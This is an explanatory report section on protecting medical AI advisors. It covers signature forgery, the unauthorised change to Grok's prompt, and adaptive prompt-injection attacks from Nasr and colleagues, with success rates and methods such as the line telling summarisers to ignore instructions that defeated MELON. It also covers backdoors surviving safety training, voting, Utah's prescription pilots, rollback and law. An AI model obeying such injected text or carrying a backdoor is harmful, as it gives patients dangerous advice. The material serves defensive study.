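This holds only while the mathematics behind the signature is too hard to break. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether these include any signature methods. The companies say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's *post-quantum* standards, newer methods that rely on different mathematics and are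 designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had expected to move their own systems to these standards several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

If an attacker learned to forge signatures, a hospital's server would accept an altered model as genuine. Makers would have to sign their existing models again with a new method, because an old signature would no longer prove that a model was genuine.

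Two-person approval might have stopped the unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, but whoever made the change got round xAI's existing review process, so the server itself should refuse any prompt that two authorised people have not signed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend something similar for new models, along with a log of who approved the model, what tests they ran and how it should behave. They admit that many such measures slow developers down, which discourages companies from adopting them. A second reviewer also does less against honest mistakes. Several reviewers missed the bug that made Claude Code forget its earlier reasoning.

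### Injection defences and attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, adapting their attacks to each one. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks worked, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

An adaptive attacker tries some text, sees how the system responds and revises the text. A second language model can do this automatically. It needs no access to the target's weights, as *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out, because it only has to send prompts and read the replies.

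| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to screen for suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

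Known attacks from fixed lists had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

The successful attacks were often simple. One presented the harmful action as a step the system required before it could do what the user had asked. Repeating the user's request doesn't prevent this attack, because the model treats the harmful action as part of carrying out that request. Another looked like a routine office notice about deleting a temporary file, which contained little that a screening model would flag.

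MELON, a cleverer defence, runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarise the material in place of the user's request. If the model takes the same action both times, the material must have caused it. Attackers who knew this added a line telling any automated system summarising the file to ignore their other instructions. The model then ignored those instructions on the second run, so MELON detected no match.

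These are worst-case figures. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and in the tests of screening models they could see the screener's confidence scores. A company that hides text in a web page gets no such feedback from a hospital's private system, although it could practise on a public chatbot. The newest models, such as Opus 5, resist injection much better even without added defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider screening models useful against unsophisticated attackers, but found that combining several did not stop a determined attacker.

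A check outside the model has done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model as an adaptive attacker, which made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

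Searching is easy there because the code looks for a known secret, whereas bad advice has no fixed wording. But the pharmacy could use the same idea for its most dangerous cases. Whenever a conversation mentions both warfarin and ibuprofen, the code could replace the model's answer with a warning written by a pharmacist. This would work whether a poisoned document, a flipped bit or an altered prompt had corrupted the model. It would fail for any combination that nobody had listed, and it might also fail if someone had deleted the warfarin from the mother's record, because the word might not appear in the conversation.

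Developers can also design the system to keep instructions separate from documents. One model sees only the user's question and decides what to look up. A second model reads the documents but can return only a fixed kind of answer, such as "interaction: yes" or "interaction: no". A hidden command in a document then cannot make the system send an email or save a memory. Nasr and colleagues did not test this kind of design. The design protects a system's actions better than its advice, because a forged leaflet could still turn "yes" into "no", and that answer alone could harm the woman asking about ibuprofen.

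### Three advisors and a vote

The pharmacy could ask three advisors and go with the majority. If each is wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong on a yes-or-no question is

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 = 0.00725,$$

or 0.725%, about a seventh of the rate for one advisor.

Now suppose that in 2% of cases a shared cause, such as a forged leaflet that all three read, makes all of them wrong. In the other 98% they make independent mistakes as before. The majority is then wrong in

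$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.00725 \approx 0.027,$$

or 2.7% of cases, and the shared cause accounts for about three-quarters of them. Adding more advisors hardly helps. Five independent ones would give a wrong majority only 0.12% of the time, but with the same shared cause the figure is 2.1%.

The pharmacy could be more cautious and send every disagreement to a pharmacist. If the advisors failed independently, all three would be wrong together in about one case in 8,000, and the pharmacist would have to answer 14% of the questions. But when the shared cause leads all three advisors to agree on the wrong answer, the question never reaches the pharmacist.

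How independent real advisors are of one another depends on what goes wrong. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check one another's work, so that one compromised developer doesn't compromise everything. This should work well against a server bug at Anthropic or a disloyal employee at OpenAI, but much less well against a falsehood on the web, because developers collect many of the same pages. Two chatbots with different names may be versions of the same open model, and competing services may rent machines from the same cloud company or install the same open-source components.

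The pharmacy can estimate part of this by giving the advisors the same 1,000 test questions. If two of them each get 50 wrong and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on only two or three questions. If they are both wrong on 20, a vote between them is worth much less than the first calculation suggests. The test can't measure a shared attack that has not happened yet. Giving each advisor a different source, such as the hospital's guidelines for one and a regulator's database for another, would at least remove one shared cause of error.

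### Utah's acne prescriptions

A person can also check the advice before anyone acts on it. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* recommends that a clinician approve high-impact actions, such as changes to a patient's medicines. Clinicians' time is expensive, so there is pressure to check less once a system has done well.

Utah is trying a gradual version with an app from Nolla Health that prescribes topical treatments to adults with non-severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards. After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample until the pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

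The first stage is good at catching common faults that were there from the start. If the system makes a serious mistake with 3% of patients, there is about a 95% chance that at least one mistake will turn up among the first 100. If the mistake affects one patient in 1,000, the chance is about 10%.

The schedule is much weaker against tampering or drift, because these may come later, when physicians are checking least. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody alters the system in the sixth month so that 0.8% of prescriptions are wrong, and that the physician samples 50 a week. The chance that a week's sample contains a wrong one is

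$$1 - 0.992^{50} \approx 33\%,$$

so the first would take about three weeks to appear, on average, and the physician would still have to recognise it. An update to the model causes a similar problem, since the first 100 approvals concerned the old version. Going back to full review after each significant update would help.

The reviews may also be less demanding than they look. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If they saw each recommendation before making up their own minds, automation bias could explain some of the agreement.

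Another Utah pilot loosens its checks only if doctors agree with the AI often enough. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors review the first 250 requests beforehand and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. They then review 1,000 afterwards, with a threshold of 99%, before moving to monthly samples. The department's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers a letter from 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board raising concerns about a pilot run by a company called Doctronic.

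Nolla's patients probably get more protection from the short list of treatments than from the reviews. The system can only choose among preapproved treatments, based on photographs of the patient's face and structured medical data. An attacker with full control of the model could make it choose the wrong acne cream but not an opioid, and the same limit applies to faults and drift. Patients could still be harmed, because doctors advise against certain acne creams in pregnancy and the app could falsely reassure someone whose rash is not acne. The list also needs protection, because anyone who can add a drug to it can remove the limit.

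### Stopping, restoring and correcting

Once a fault is discovered, the operator has to decide whether to switch the advisor off. Tests by Wu and colleagues suggest that a slightly degraded chatbot may be better than none for someone with no other source of advice. A pharmacy that switches its chatbot off can send the questions to its pharmacists instead. If the fault affects a single subject, the operator can block that subject and leave the rest running.

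The next step is usually to go back to the last sound version. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in April 2025, after changing the system prompt as a stopgap. Restoring the weights, prompt, software and document library together is safest, because nobody may have tested a mixture of old and new parts. Anthropic's dropped-token bug became serious when engineers removed one old workaround and kept the code around it.

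Rolling back does not help if the medical guidance has changed or if the approved model was already poisoned. It can also reopen a security hole that the update had closed. Further training does not reliably fix a poisoned model either. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* cites research by Anthropic in which backdoors survived all three usual kinds of safety training. Souly and colleagues did see a backdoor fade with more training on clean text, but a hospital that doesn't know the trigger would have trouble confirming that the backdoor was gone. The hospital would do better to replace the model with one whose origin it can verify.

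The operator then has to find the people who got bad advice. *MedLog*, a logging system developed by Noori and colleagues, records every use of a medical AI system, including the server, time, model version, patient, input, output and, where possible, what happened to the patient afterwards. In New York, it stored 2.9 million records on about 791,000 patients in 244 days, so this kind of logging is feasible for a large hospital system.

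In the earlier invented example, a fault affected 8,000 of an advisor's million answers a day and made 400 of them harmful. Without records, the operator would have to warn a million people to reach the 400 who received harmful answers. If the log shows which server handled each question, the operator can narrow the search to 8,000 answers, then put those questions to a sound version and look for differences. If a sound version would answer 5% of repeated questions differently anyway, this check would flag about 380 of the other 7,600 answers as well as the 400 harmful ones, for a total of about 780, which staff could read through.

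The same log is a detailed record of people's illnesses. A hospital that deletes it early to protect their privacy, or keeps only a sample to save space, won't be able to trace everyone.

Logs can also show that the approved version needs changing. In Bern, doctors complained that the BEACON system raised too many alarms just after patients arrived in intensive care. The MedLog records confirmed that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour, when doctors were already watching the patient closely, and the hospital stopped sending those alarms to doctors.

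A correction should explain what was wrong and what to do now. If the mother has been taking ibuprofen for a week, her daughter needs a message telling her to ring a pharmacist or doctor straight away, not a notice about "degraded quality". The message should come by phone or text, because the daughter may never open the chatbot again. The operator also has to correct any copies of the advice. If another program wrote it into the mother's medical record, it can mislead her doctors long after the chatbot is working properly.

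Restoring the model leaves its memories in place. Deleting all of them would remove a planted note, but it would also remove the true note that the mother takes warfarin. The operator should delete only the notes that came from the attacker's page or from the period of the attack. This requires the assistant to store the source and date of each note. MedLog can keep snapshots of an advisor's memory, which would let a hospital check what the memory contained earlier.

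### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and may achieve this through backups and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, their makers must also take measures against poisoned training data and pre-trained models, and against inputs designed to cause mistakes.

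These duties are not yet in force. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for standalone high-risk systems. The deadline for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover is August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes mostly provided more time. The Act's transparency rules, which require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, took effect on 2 August 2026, but they do nothing to keep the advice sound.

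Many advisors fall outside Article 15. The Act's original list of standalone high-risk uses includes credit scoring and emergency triage, but not recommending investment funds. The Act also does not apply to military systems such as Maven. The pharmacy's chatbot would probably count as high-risk only if it qualified as a medical device that needs outside approval.

In the United States, a company that changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance, so the company can make those changes without a new application. In its December 2024 guidance on AI devices, the agency asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for testing them and an assessment of their risks. Such a plan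 works for scheduled updates, but it can't cover a change that a language model's supplier makes without telling the company.

Congress has exempted certain software for doctors from these rules too, partly on the condition that the doctors can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. The trials of flawed advice suggest that doctors often don't check even when they can. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah's pilot of the acne app raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission, and that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones.

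Utah's contract with Nolla is more concrete. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to use integrity checks on its software, firmware and information, as applicable, and to keep its test systems separate from the live ones. If Nolla advertises a product to a user, it has to label the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship. It also can't use its terms of service to exclude liability for physical harm that the AI's outputs cause. A patient who sued would still have to show what the system had recommended to her, and she would probably need Nolla's records to do so.
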